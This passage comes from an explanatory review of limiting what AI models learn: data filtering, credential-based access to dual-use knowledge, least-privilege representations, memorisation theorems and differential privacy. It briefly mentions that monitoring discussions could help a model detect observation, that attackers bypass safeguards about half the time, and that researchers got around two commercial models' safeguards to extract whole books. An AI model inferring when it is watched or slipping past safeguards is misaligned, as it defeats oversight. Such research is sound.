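| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
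| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic, but every correction worked better on it. The last row exaggerates its advantage, because strong steering also did more damage to its general predictions. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, which left about the same prediction error on ordinary text. The 4chan model's toxicity score was still much lower, at 8.2 compared with 19.8. On a second set of prompts, the same settings gave scores of 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the clean one, so the 4chan data gave no benefit there.

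*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the behaviour of AI systems. Many of the documents it uses to encourage good behaviour describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. But the paper also suggests filtering out especially harmful examples, and warns that detailed discussions of monitoring could help a model infer when someone is observing its reasoning.

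Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical content out of a model's training can make refusal training work better. They taught filtered models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions. The model whose training data had blank markers in place of medical words refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. But the model that had read medical words without learning to predict them refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, and the one trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

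Rathi and Radford don't think their result contradicts the work on toxicity. A model that has never trained on medical words can learn to refuse whenever it meets unfamiliar words, but toxic remarks often consist of familiar words, so the model has to understand what they mean together. Rathi and Radford checked this by applying simple classifiers to the filtered models' representations. The classifiers struggled to tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease, even though they could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as with an unfiltered model.

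Toxicity is mostly a way of using language, while medicine is a body of knowledge with its own vocabulary. The technical parts of weapons-making resemble medicine, so the 4chan experiments are weak evidence against filtering them out of training data. Fraud and manipulation are probably closer to toxicity, since a fraudulent letter can use the same words as an honest one. A developer could reasonably teach a model about fraud and leave out virology. But a model that refuses everything about virology will also refuse people with good reasons to ask.

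### Dangerous knowledge with good uses

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and its wording doesn't reveal which. Roland and colleagues point out the same problem in computer security, where the same knowledge can help people protect systems or attack them. If a developer withholds this knowledge from everyone, defenders lose it too, even when attackers can get it elsewhere.

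Withholding knowledge about pathogens would affect few requests. Wybitul estimates that about 0.85% of queries to AI models concern pathogens. But the loss could be large for the people who make them. Wybitul cites a study that found leading models had more tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out, than 94% of expert virologists.

Wybitul would therefore keep the knowledge in the model and check who is asking. Experts would sort sensitive material into categories by risk, and the provider would decide what proof of identity or training each category requires. When the model produced an answer, a classifier would identify its category, and the system would check whether the user had the right credentials. In Wybitul's example from biology, anyone could get basic knowledge, but users would need identification for gene-editing protocols and a biosafety certificate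 for details of viral surface proteins. If the classifier was unsure, the system could allow the answer but keep a more detailed record for review.

This would clearly help legitimate users whose requests providers already refuse, because they could get an answer by proving who they are. Extending it to answers that are now freely available would inconvenience some legitimate users and link people's names to sensitive questions, and researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access. Wybitul also acknowledges the harder problem that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work needs.

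*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) makes a similar case for giving cyber defenders special access. It suggests researching ways to restrict a general model to specific defensive functions, so that a security team doesn't also get help with biology.

Developers could instead give different users models with different knowledge, as GRAM does with its switchable modules. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of restricted topics in their collection of children's stories from 4 to 20, the model stayed nearly as good as an ordinary one at permitted topics, though it retained slightly more knowledge of the restricted ones. Rathi and Radford suggest a simpler arrangement for models whose weights stay private, in which the public uses a filtered version and trusted users use a complete one. They expect that a developer could add the missing material to a filtered model fairly efficiently through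 further training.

Giving different users versions of a model with different knowledge answers much of the dual-use argument. Virologists can still get help, and the public version could reveal much less if a classifier fails. But this approach still depends on checking who the users are, and it is less precise than controlling individual answers. A virology module would give an approved user access to everything it contained, while a classifier could allow a question about vaccines and block a more dangerous one.

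The two approaches can also be combined. Wybitul proposes storing restricted knowledge in expert modules and checking a user's credentials whenever the model activates one. This would limit both which parts of the model learn the restricted knowledge and who can use those parts. An attacker who avoided the check by keeping a module inactive would also lose the knowledge in it. Nobody had tested this design when Wybitul proposed it.

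### What the view concedes about published weights

O'Brien and colleagues write that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when all access to the model is through interfaces that the developer monitors. Even then, sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*.

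A developer who publishes the weights gives up that monitoring, along with any check on who the users are. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that its controls focus mainly on proprietary models, and suggests that companies that host open models may also need to control access. Those hosts' controls would not affect anyone who runs a copy on their own computers. For published models, supporters of broad learning must therefore accept either some limit on what the model learns or the risk that anyone can use everything it has learned.

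This also weakens the case for relying on access controls for closed models. The same update to the *International AI Safety Report* puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A skill that a company offers only to verified users today could be available to anyone within about a year, unless the developers of open-weight models keep it out of their training.

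## Does a task have a smallest amount of information it needs?

A penalty on surplus information can make a model safer only if there is information its task doesn't need. Ideally, each task would need a definite minimum amount of information, and anything above that would be surplus. Fischer's networks came close to such a minimum when they classified pictures of clothes. Other tasks seem to need much more information than their answers contain, because the answers are uncertain or the tasks are broad.

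### Overlearning and the cost of censoring

In 2019 Song and Shmatikov introduced the term "overlearning" to describe how their gender classifier learned to recognise race and identity, although its training objective included neither. They then tested whether a network could do without such attributes by censoring its representation, that is, training the network to predict the label while hiding one chosen attribute. One method trains a second network to guess the attribute and rewards the main network when the guesses are wrong. Another adds a penalty for information about the attribute to the bottleneck objective. The table shows the results for the second method.

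| Task | Attribute to hide | Task accuracy, before and after | Accuracy at guessing the attribute, before and after | Blind guess at the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Race | 90.4%, 88.2% | 62.2%, 53.3% | 42.5% |
| Gender of a face (500 people) | Identity | 98.8%, 97.7% | 33.7%, 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Exact type of scene | 91.4%, 89.8% | 31.0%, 2.3% | 1.4% |
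| Whose face it is | Whether two faces come from the same photo | 77.3%, 29.6% | 88.0%, 82.0% | 68.5% |

The loss of accuracy varied widely. The indoor-outdoor network lost 1.6 percentage points and revealed almost nothing about the type of scene, while the face-recognition network lost most of its accuracy and still revealed a good deal about which faces came from the same photo. On tweets, censoring with a rival network cut accuracy at predicting the author's age from 76% to 58%, but reduced an attacker's success rate at naming the author only from 38% to 34%.

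Attackers can also partly undo censoring. Song and Shmatikov trained another network to convert censored representations into approximations of uncensored ones. This let them correctly infer race 59% of the time from a gender classifier censored through adversarial training, compared with 53% without the extra network.

Hiding an attribute in a model's last layer leaves it in the earlier layers, and someone who has the model can build a new classifier on those to recover it. Censoring the first layer of a gender classifier mostly prevented this. It lowered accuracy at gender by less than 2 points at a mild setting and by 45 points at the strongest. Early layers are hard to censor because they hold general visual features. Song and Shmatikov found that the early layers of networks trained to recognise gender and of networks trained to recognise race or identity had learned very similar features.

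Larger and newer models overlearn too. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five models that turn brain scans into general-purpose representations. None had been trained to recognise sex, but a simple classifier could predict it from their representations with 68% to 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Song and Shmatikov concluded that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks, and that perhaps no set of features reveals a person's gender without also revealing race. Their result on indoor and outdoor scenes shows that overlearning isn't intrinsic to every task. Failed attempts at censoring can't rule out a better method, because that would take a proof.

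### A formal definition of least privilege

Stadler and colleagues looked for such a proof. They imagine a person who sends a company a representation Z of a photograph X, so that the company can predict a label Y without seeing the photograph. The representation's utility is

log₂(accuracy of the best guess at Y from Z ÷ accuracy of the best blind guess at Y).

These bits count how many times the accuracy doubles, so they differ from bits of mutual information. The theorem below holds for either measure of utility.

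Whoever receives a label also receives any information it reveals about other attributes. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage, and no training method can remove it. In their face dataset, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of about −0.31, so an app that receives only a person's attractiveness rating also gets a hint about their gender. A company can't list every attribute its labels might reveal, so the researchers suggest that it test the most sensitive ones and tell its users the results.

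A fair definition of least privilege should count only what the representation reveals beyond the label. For any attribute S, the extra leak is

log₂(accuracy of the best guess at S from Z and Y ÷ accuracy of the best guess at S from Y alone).

A representation satisfies the least-privilege principle at level γ if the extra leak is at most γ for every possible attribute. An attribute can be anything that depends on the photograph, the label or both, even if it is partly random.

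Theorem 2 of the paper mainly assumes that every label is possible for every input, however unlikely. Under that assumption, no representation can have a utility above γ and also satisfy the principle at level γ, so the worst extra leak is at least as large as the utility. The assumption is realistic when people disagree about the right label, as they might about whether someone in a photograph is smiling.

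The proof depends on the fact that a label which is possible for every input rules none of them out and only makes some more likely than others. One can therefore design an attribute that cancels out this change in the odds, so that the label doesn't help in guessing the attribute and the representation is as revealing as if nobody had seen the label. A representation also can't reveal more about the label than about the input, because it was computed only from the input.

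### The theorem applied to shapes and colours

In the earlier example of red and blue squares and circles, the label matches the shape 90% of the time, so both labels are possible for every picture. A representation that stores the shape raises the accuracy of guessing the label from 50% to 90%, which gives a utility of log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits.

The representation leaks only about 0.15 extra bits about the shape itself, because someone who knows the label can already guess the shape with 90% accuracy, and the representation raises this to 100%. The worst case involves a more unusual attribute, which divides the shape that the label makes likelier into nine equally likely kinds and leaves the other shape whole. If the label is "square", there are nine kinds of square and one kind of circle, each with a probability of 10%, so the best guess from the label alone is right 10% of the time.

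The stored shape improves on this. Nine times in ten it is a square, and a guess among the nine kinds is right one time in nine. Otherwise it is a circle, and the guess is certain to be right. The overall accuracy is

0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2.

The accuracy has doubled from 10% to 20%, so the leak is 1 bit, which is more than the utility. Randomly flipping the stored shape 10% of the time reduces the utility to 0.71 bits and the worst leak to 0.85 bits, so the leak is still larger.

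Without label noise, the label always matches the shape, so anyone who has the label already knows the shape, and the extra leak is zero for every attribute. Stadler and colleagues prove this for any task in which the input determines the label. Under the same condition, the surplus in Fischer's objective can be zero, so such a task has a minimum that a model can reach.

This change is abrupt. If the label matches the shape 99.9% of the time, dividing the likelier shape into 999 kinds gives an attribute that an attacker can guess with 0.1% accuracy from the label alone and 0.2% with the representation. The worst leak is still 1 bit, because the theorem's measure treats this doubling the same way as a rise from 50% to 100%.

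### What attackers could infer from faces

To test the theorem, Stadler and colleagues used about 13,000 photographs of faces and chose 12 attributes that people might reasonably label differently, such as smiling or having an oval face. They trained a network to predict one attribute, then trained attackers to guess the others. One attacker saw only the label, and another also saw the representation.

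For each of the 12 tasks, at least one other attribute had an extra leak larger than the network's utility. A network trained to detect smiling helped the attacker tell whether a person was white, and one trained to detect oval faces revealed a lot about gender. The researchers then censored whichever attribute had leaked most for each task. That attribute then leaked less, but another leaked more, and every network still had at least one attribute whose extra leak exceeded the network's utility.

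They found the same pattern with a larger network, in several layers, and on hospital records. When they used another censoring method on census records, leakage exceeded the network's utility for two of the four sensitive attributes they tested.

The theorem doesn't imply that the worst attribute will be one that anybody has named, so these experiments add to it. But comparing a leak with utility can make the leak look more serious than it is. If 80% of faces have the same label, even a perfect network has a utility of only log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 bits, and a modest leak can exceed that.

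### What the theorem leaves open

The worst-case attribute may be harmless. In the example, the representation doesn't help anyone tell the nine kinds of square apart. It adds only whether this particular label is one of the wrong ones, which hardly needs protecting. The definition also allows attributes that depend on the label as well as the picture, as the nine kinds do. If the attacker were interested only in attributes of the picture, storing the shape could never leak more than 0.15 bits beyond the label, far less than its utility. So a developer who cares about ordinary attributes may face a much milder trade-off between utility and leakage than the theorem suggests.

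Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that protecting a narrower class of attributes might allow a better trade-off, but point out that this would abandon earlier researchers' promise to reveal "nothing else". As a test of that promise, their result is convincing. They also prove that any representation noisy enough to satisfy local differential privacy, a standard guarantee that no output makes one input much more plausible than another, satisfies the least-privilege principle at the same level. Some researchers had hoped that least-privilege learning would offer a better trade-off than differential privacy, but these results show that it can't.

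The theorem doesn't prevent a developer from hiding one named attribute. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model for tables of data that learns to make a chosen attribute, such as gender, harder to read from its representations. Its score for predicting the intended label fell only from 0.834 to 0.805, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. This is a reasonable way to protect a short list of attributes, but the developer has to name each one.

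Some attributes are part of the task. Age can help to cause a disease, for example, so representing age may legitimately help a network diagnose it. To separate reliance on demographics from real biology, *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) erases an attribute from medical models' representations and compares how much performance drops among patients matched by age. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) finds that classifiers can read sex and age from the representations of X-ray models, but cautions that this doesn't show the models used them as shortcuts to a diagnosis.

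Finally, because the theorem is about representations, it puts no lower limit on the facts or skills in a model's weights. (*No More, No Less* (2026) uses the phrase "least-privilege language models" in another sense, for trained models whose operators can restrict what they use when they run.)

### What happens when the task widens

In each of these tasks, the developer knows in advance the one question the model must answer. Suppose instead that a model has to store a representation of a coloured shape before it receives a question about either the shape or the colour. It needs to keep both bits. If a picture had 20 independent yes-or-no features and the question could be about any of them, the model would need all 20 bits. Fedzechkina and colleagues raised this difficulty about bottlenecks for general-purpose models.

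The same is true of knowledge about how the world works. A robot can plan with a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that such a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this precise by defining a model as good enough if it updates the robot's estimates of future reward the same way the real environment would, for chosen sets of strategies and estimates.

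*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that a model that meets this standard can leave out anything unrelated to the task. It can even do better than a model with the same limited capacity that is built to predict everything. But each strategy or estimate the developer adds to the standard can rule out models that were good enough before. With enough additions, only the true model of the environment is left, provided it was among the candidates.

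### Why general agents need world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals. The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals. The agent doesn't need to have a separate world model or be trained to build one.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe completely. Every state is reachable from every other, at least two actions are available, and the probabilities of different outcomes don't change over time. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. A step could be taking an action, reaching a state immediately or reaching it eventually. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

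Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then work out how the environment behaves. If P is the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an outcome probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n is 51 and 0.0105 when n is 5,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment.

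The method resembles offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door ten times, returning to the same spot after each push, and the door opens with a probability of 0.7. For a given number r, the robot can aim for at most r openings or for more than r, and its first action shows which it has chosen. An ideal robot picks whichever is more likely, so it aims for more than r openings when r is 6 or less, and for at most r when r is 7 or more. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can infer that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. Repeating this for every action and state recovers the whole world model.

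Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents that the theorem's guarantee did not cover, because they failed completely at some goals. They trained these agents on limited experience of a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error in the recovered world model still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Even that small environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities for a general agent to encode, and doubling the number of states quadruples that number. Real environments have regularities that allow a much shorter description, but an agent that is competent at every goal still needs a description of the whole environment. The minimum amount of information becomes so large for a broad task because almost any fact about the environment affects the best way to reach some goal.

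The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which can be optimal without their choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Agents can also remain ignorant of rare events. For example, with the same δ and an n of 51, the error for an outcome with a probability of 0.001 can be nearly seven times that probability. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

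### How broad a task has to be

The theorem's goals are unusual because the agent has to bet directly on how often things happen. An agent that wins every bet about a door obviously has to know how often the door opens. Whether the theorem applies to a real system depends on whether that system's goals require the same knowledge in some other way.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that a much smaller range of goals is enough, namely those that offer a choice between just two sequences. It also extended the original result to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state, as long as δ is below one half.

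But the extension to hidden states works only because the goals still refer to the true state of the environment. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent may not need the world model. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing how the states differ. Cifuentes leaves open how much an agent must know in less extreme cases. That question matters for a system like a refund assistant, because its developer judges it by letters and decisions.

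Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that if goals can be arbitrarily long, every suboptimal agent will fall below any fixed standard on some of them. They therefore test one action and outcome at a time. If an agent performs well on goals that isolate one outcome, its choices must encode that outcome's probability accurately, even if the rest of its world model is wrong.

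In one experiment, an agent learned a maze of 625 positions from limited experience. It could reliably fetch a key and open a door in places that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch a pen and write on paper in places that had failed. The test requires the true probabilities or good estimates of them, so it is easier to use in a simulator than in the real world.

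*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves a similar result for agents that are competent with a limited set of actions. Such an agent must have a world model that covers those actions, but not necessarily any others. In the paper's experiment, a language model predicted what would happen as a simulated robot arm moved three blocks together. When the planner considered only actions that the language model judged feasible, the robot finished in five steps on average. When it considered every action, the robot hadn't finished after ten. This shows that a partial model can be enough to plan with. But the language model had already trained on a broad range of text, so the restriction reduced the planner's search without reducing what the model had learned.

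The minimum therefore depends on the goals a developer expects the model to handle. The theorems give no reason for a refund assistant to learn virology, because its goals don't depend on what viruses do. An agent that had to plan experiments in any biology laboratory would need much of that knowledge, and removing the knowledge would leave the agent unable to plan some of the experiments.

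## Does accurate learning require memorising irrelevant details?

A refund assistant may not need virology, but its developer still has to train it on individual customers' letters. Ideally, the model would learn the general pattern and retain nothing else from the letters. Penalising information in the weights pushes a model in this direction. For some tasks, however, researchers have proved that a model can come close to the best possible accuracy only if its weights hold a great deal of information about individual training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

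### Rare cases and the long tail

Successful models memorise a lot, as Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, although textbooks usually treat memorisation as a failure to learn. Image and text classifiers often reproduce the labels of 95% to 100% of their training examples, including wrong labels, even when they label only 50% to 80% of new examples correctly. Feldman attributes this memorisation to the number of different kinds of example in a typical dataset.

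Photographs of birds, for instance, vary by species, distance and background. A few combinations are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. In a collection of photographs, some combinations will appear only once. If the model can't work out the label of such a photograph from the others, it has to memorise that photograph to label similar ones correctly in future.

Whether memorising a one-off example is worthwhile depends on how common its kind is. If the kind makes up about one in n of all photographs, remembering the example improves accuracy on new photographs by about 1/n. If the kind will hardly ever come up again, remembering the example gains almost nothing. The learner has seen only one photograph in either case, so it can't distinguish them, and a learner that doesn't memorise oddities will also miss rare kinds that matter. The same reasoning applies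 when labels may be wrong. Remembering the label on a one-off example gives the best expected accuracy as long as the label is more likely to be right than wrong.

Feldman counts a label as memorised when the model gets an example right after training on it but probably wouldn't have done so without it. He then proves that

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong),

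where τ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once in the training data. In his numerical example there are 50,000 kinds, the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten possible labels, the best achievable error is about 15%. A model that doesn't memorise the one-offs does about 7 percentage points worse.

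The extra errors fall on rare kinds, which may be minority groups of people. If hardly any kinds have a frequency near 1/n, a learner that doesn't memorise loses almost no accuracy. The theorem assumes that the learner can't predict the one-off labels in some other way. A model with broad pretraining may have been trained on a field guide's description of a rare bird, so it probably needs to memorise fewer cases than a classifier trained from scratch.

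### When a model has to store whole examples

Feldman's result is about memorising labels, which are only a few bits each, so it alone wouldn't worry a patient whose medical record was in the training data. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) showed in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that accurate learning can require memorising nearly everything in an example.

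In one task, every example is a string of d bits that belongs to one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the bits at a few randomly chosen positions, and every other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The learner is given n strings labelled with their clusters and must then identify the cluster a new string comes from.

Suppose d is 10,000, each cluster fixes about 400 positions, and there are 10,000 equally common clusters and 10,000 training strings. About 3,700 of the strings will be the only one from their cluster. Two strings from the same cluster agree on the 400 fixed positions and, by chance, on about half of the other 9,600, or about 5,200 in total. Two unrelated strings agree on about 5,000, give or take 50. The gap of 200 is four times the usual variation, so a learner that keeps every string in full can usually find the right cluster by looking for the closest match.

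Only 4% of what the learner keeps is relevant. If it already knew the fixed positions, it could store just 20 of them for each cluster, since an unrelated string has only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20. But it can't tell from a single string which positions are fixed and which are random. If it saves space by keeping a random half of the positions, the average gap in matches between a string from the same cluster and an unrelated one shrinks to 100, and the usual variation shrinks to about 35. About one unrelated string in 430 will then match a new string better than a typical member of the new string's cluster does, which means about nine false matches among 3,700 candidates.

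Dropping half the positions is a crude way to save space, but Brown and colleagues proved that no cleverer method avoids the problem. For any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible,

I(X; M | P) ≥ c × n × d,

where X is the training data, M is the model, P is the true pattern and c is a constant that doesn't shrink as n and d grow. The left-hand side is excess memorisation, the quantity that Morris and colleagues later adapted for language models. The training data holds about n × d bits in total, so the model has to store a fixed fraction of everything it was shown, and most of that is irrelevant.

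A second task is closer to language modelling. Each source has a hidden string of random bits, and the learner sees a noisy copy of the string up to a random point. Later, it must predict the bit that follows a different cutoff point. Any bit could be the one it needs, so it can't safely discard any. As a learner's accuracy approaches the best possible, its model has to contain almost all the information in the one-off examples.

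These theorems concern how much information the model holds, but an attacker might not be able to extract it. To test this, Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial data from the cluster task, then tried to reconstruct the one-off strings by querying the trained models. They recovered more than 97% of the bits on average.

The result assumes that the clusters are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with another, and that the learner doesn't know in advance which details matter. It also assumes that there are about as many clusters as examples, so many examples are the only one from their cluster, and that the model has to be nearly as accurate as possible. Learning from real text can require less memorisation. A model that has read thousands of letters can learn that a reference number rarely affects how to answer a letter, even if it has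 seen only one letter about a particular kind of fault. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a significant simplification for language and images, but they expect a weaker version of the result to hold without it, provided that useful and irrelevant details are mixed together and the learner can't tell them apart.

### How more examples reduce memorisation

In the cluster task, a learner can tell the fixed positions from the others once it has seen enough examples from a cluster, because only the fixed positions keep the same value in every example. Brown and colleagues note that roughly log d examples are enough, which is about 13 when d is 10,000.

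Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how quickly the required memorisation falls as the number of training examples from a cluster, n, grows. They simplified the task to deciding whether a new example belongs to that cluster or to the background.

The argument starts from the weak relationship between a new example and the training examples. They all come from the same cluster, but each has its own random details, so most of what a model stores about the training examples doesn't help it classify the new one. If at most a fraction ρ of the stored information carries over, and reliable classification requires roughly one bit of information about the new example, then the model must store at least about 1/ρ bits about the training examples. Excess memorisation is what remains after subtracting whatever the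 model has learned about the cluster itself.

The researchers chose tasks that a learner can solve from a single example. In that case ρ is about 1/d, so the learner needs about d bits of excess memorisation. In two of the tasks, every position leans slightly towards a value typical of the cluster. More examples help to average out the noise, so ρ grows to about n/d and the requirement falls to about d/n bits. If d is 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, one example requires about 10,000 bits, while 100 examples require about 100 bits in total, or one bit each. For one of these tasks, the researchers also showed that the requirement almost disappears once n is well above the square root of d.

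It falls much faster in the task with fixed positions, roughly as d/2²ⁿ, so three examples require only about 156 bits. The learner can discard any position where the three examples disagree. In the earlier illustration, about 2,400 of the 9,600 random positions would still agree by chance, so the 400 fixed positions would make up one in seven of those remaining, up from one in 25. The learner then needs to store far fewer positions to recognise the cluster. It can never rule out a position this way in the tasks where every position leans slightly.

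A modest amount of extra data doesn't remove the problem when there are many clusters. With 10,000 equally common clusters and about 92,000 examples, only about nine clusters would have a single example, so the 2021 result would imply hardly any memorisation. But at the slower rate, a cluster with nine examples still requires about 1,100 bits, and these amounts add up across clusters.

Feldman and colleagues argue that language models face many problems of this kind, because predicting the next word involves recognising which earlier passages a new passage resembles, and many types of passage are rare. This is plausible, but nobody can directly measure the equivalent of d or ρ for real text, so the theorems don't give a figure for how much a language model has to memorise.

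### Why collecting less data can increase memorisation

These results show that minimising the data an organisation collects can conflict with minimising what a model retains, whatever training method the developer uses.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to recognise a rare disease from patient records of 10,000 bits each, and the disease behaves like the tasks with the slower rate. If the hospital collects one patient's record, an accurate model must store nearly the whole record. If it collects 100, the model needs to store only about one bit per patient. Collecting fewer records therefore reduces the privacy risk from the hospital's files but increases the risk from leaked weights. A stopping rule for data collection based only on accuracy would not account for this tradeoff.

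The extra records have to include more patients with the rare disease. Another 100,000 records of common illnesses would leave the one patient who has it just as exposed. Collecting more records also creates risks, since the hospital has to hold them at least until training ends.

The hospital could also give up accuracy on rare cases, but a small loss wouldn't be enough. The 2025 bounds apply to any model that does clearly better than guessing, so the hospital would have to stop relying on the model for those cases altogether. If the model passed unfamiliar cases to a doctor, it wouldn't have to memorise the only example of a disease. The refund company could also send unusual letters to its staff. This is probably the easiest way to reconcile the two kinds of minimisation when a task is narrow and people are available to handle exceptions. It is harder for a general-purpose model, because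 its users often ask about unusual things.

### What real models have memorised

Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can hold about 450 megabytes, which is enough for about 7,000 novels if good compression reduces English to about one bit per character. The precision of the weights doesn't set this limit, since storing each weight with twice as many digits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

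Developers train most modern language models on far more text than that, so Morris and colleagues predict that nobody could reliably tell whether an average text was in a model's training data. But we can infer little from an average about the texts that a model has memorised best.

Models store many obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as when a little-known institution was founded. Even someone who knew that the year fell between 1500 and 2025 would need about 9 more bits of information to identify it. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Better training methods have therefore not removed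 the need to store such facts. These facts are irrelevant to a refund assistant, but a general-purpose model needs them to answer users who ask about them.

Other researchers have recovered training text directly. Feldman and colleagues cite an estimate by Milad Nasr and colleagues that an attacker could extract at least 0.85% of the training data of the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. The extracted text included personal addresses. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues report extracting large amounts of copyrighted text from four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their safeguards. The researchers got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce four whole books almost word for word, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

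Unlike the one-off examples in the theorems, these novels are quoted and copied all over the internet. A model probably trains on the same passages many times, and storing them reduces its prediction error each time. The extracted books are evidence that ordinary training can store very long texts in the weights, but not that the models needed those texts to be accurate at anything else.

### Differential privacy

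Developers can limit memorisation with differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It restricts how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Training involves chance, so the same data could produce many different models. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. Under the standard definition, given for instance in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

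Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every S. When ε is small, including the example hardly changes the odds of any outcome. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where this fails.

Unlike the protection from output filters and refusal training, this guarantee holds whatever people later do to the model, unless they use the training data again. A thief could fine-tune the weights or query them for years without learning more about the example than the guarantee allows.

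The usual method calculates a separate adjustment to the model's weights for each training example, shrinks any adjustment that is too large, and adds random noise to the total. A single example has too little influence to stand out from the noise. But when thousands of examples share a pattern, their adjustments push the weights in the same direction and add up, while the noise stays the same size.

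The long-tail argument predicts that training with a small ε will reduce accuracy, because the model can't memorise one-off cases. Feldman cites earlier experiments in which differential privacy reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a harder image collection. Brown and colleagues add that in their tasks, the examples a model must memorise are unique cases from small groups, which are the most likely to be sensitive. Because differential privacy keeps the model from memorising these cases, the people it protects best may also get the least accurate results.

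### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, if the model would have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a certain answer when trained without a particular sequence, training with that sequence could raise the chance to at most about seven in a million.

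"VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model" tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma produced no exact or near matches. All the earlier Gemma models tested, which were trained without differential privacy, had memorised a detectable amount.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and of GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019.

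| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. It fell furthest behind Gemma 3 on trivia, as we would expect from the long-tail argument, since many trivia answers appear in only a few documents. The gap isn't entirely due to privacy, because Gemma 3 is also a newer design trained in a different way.

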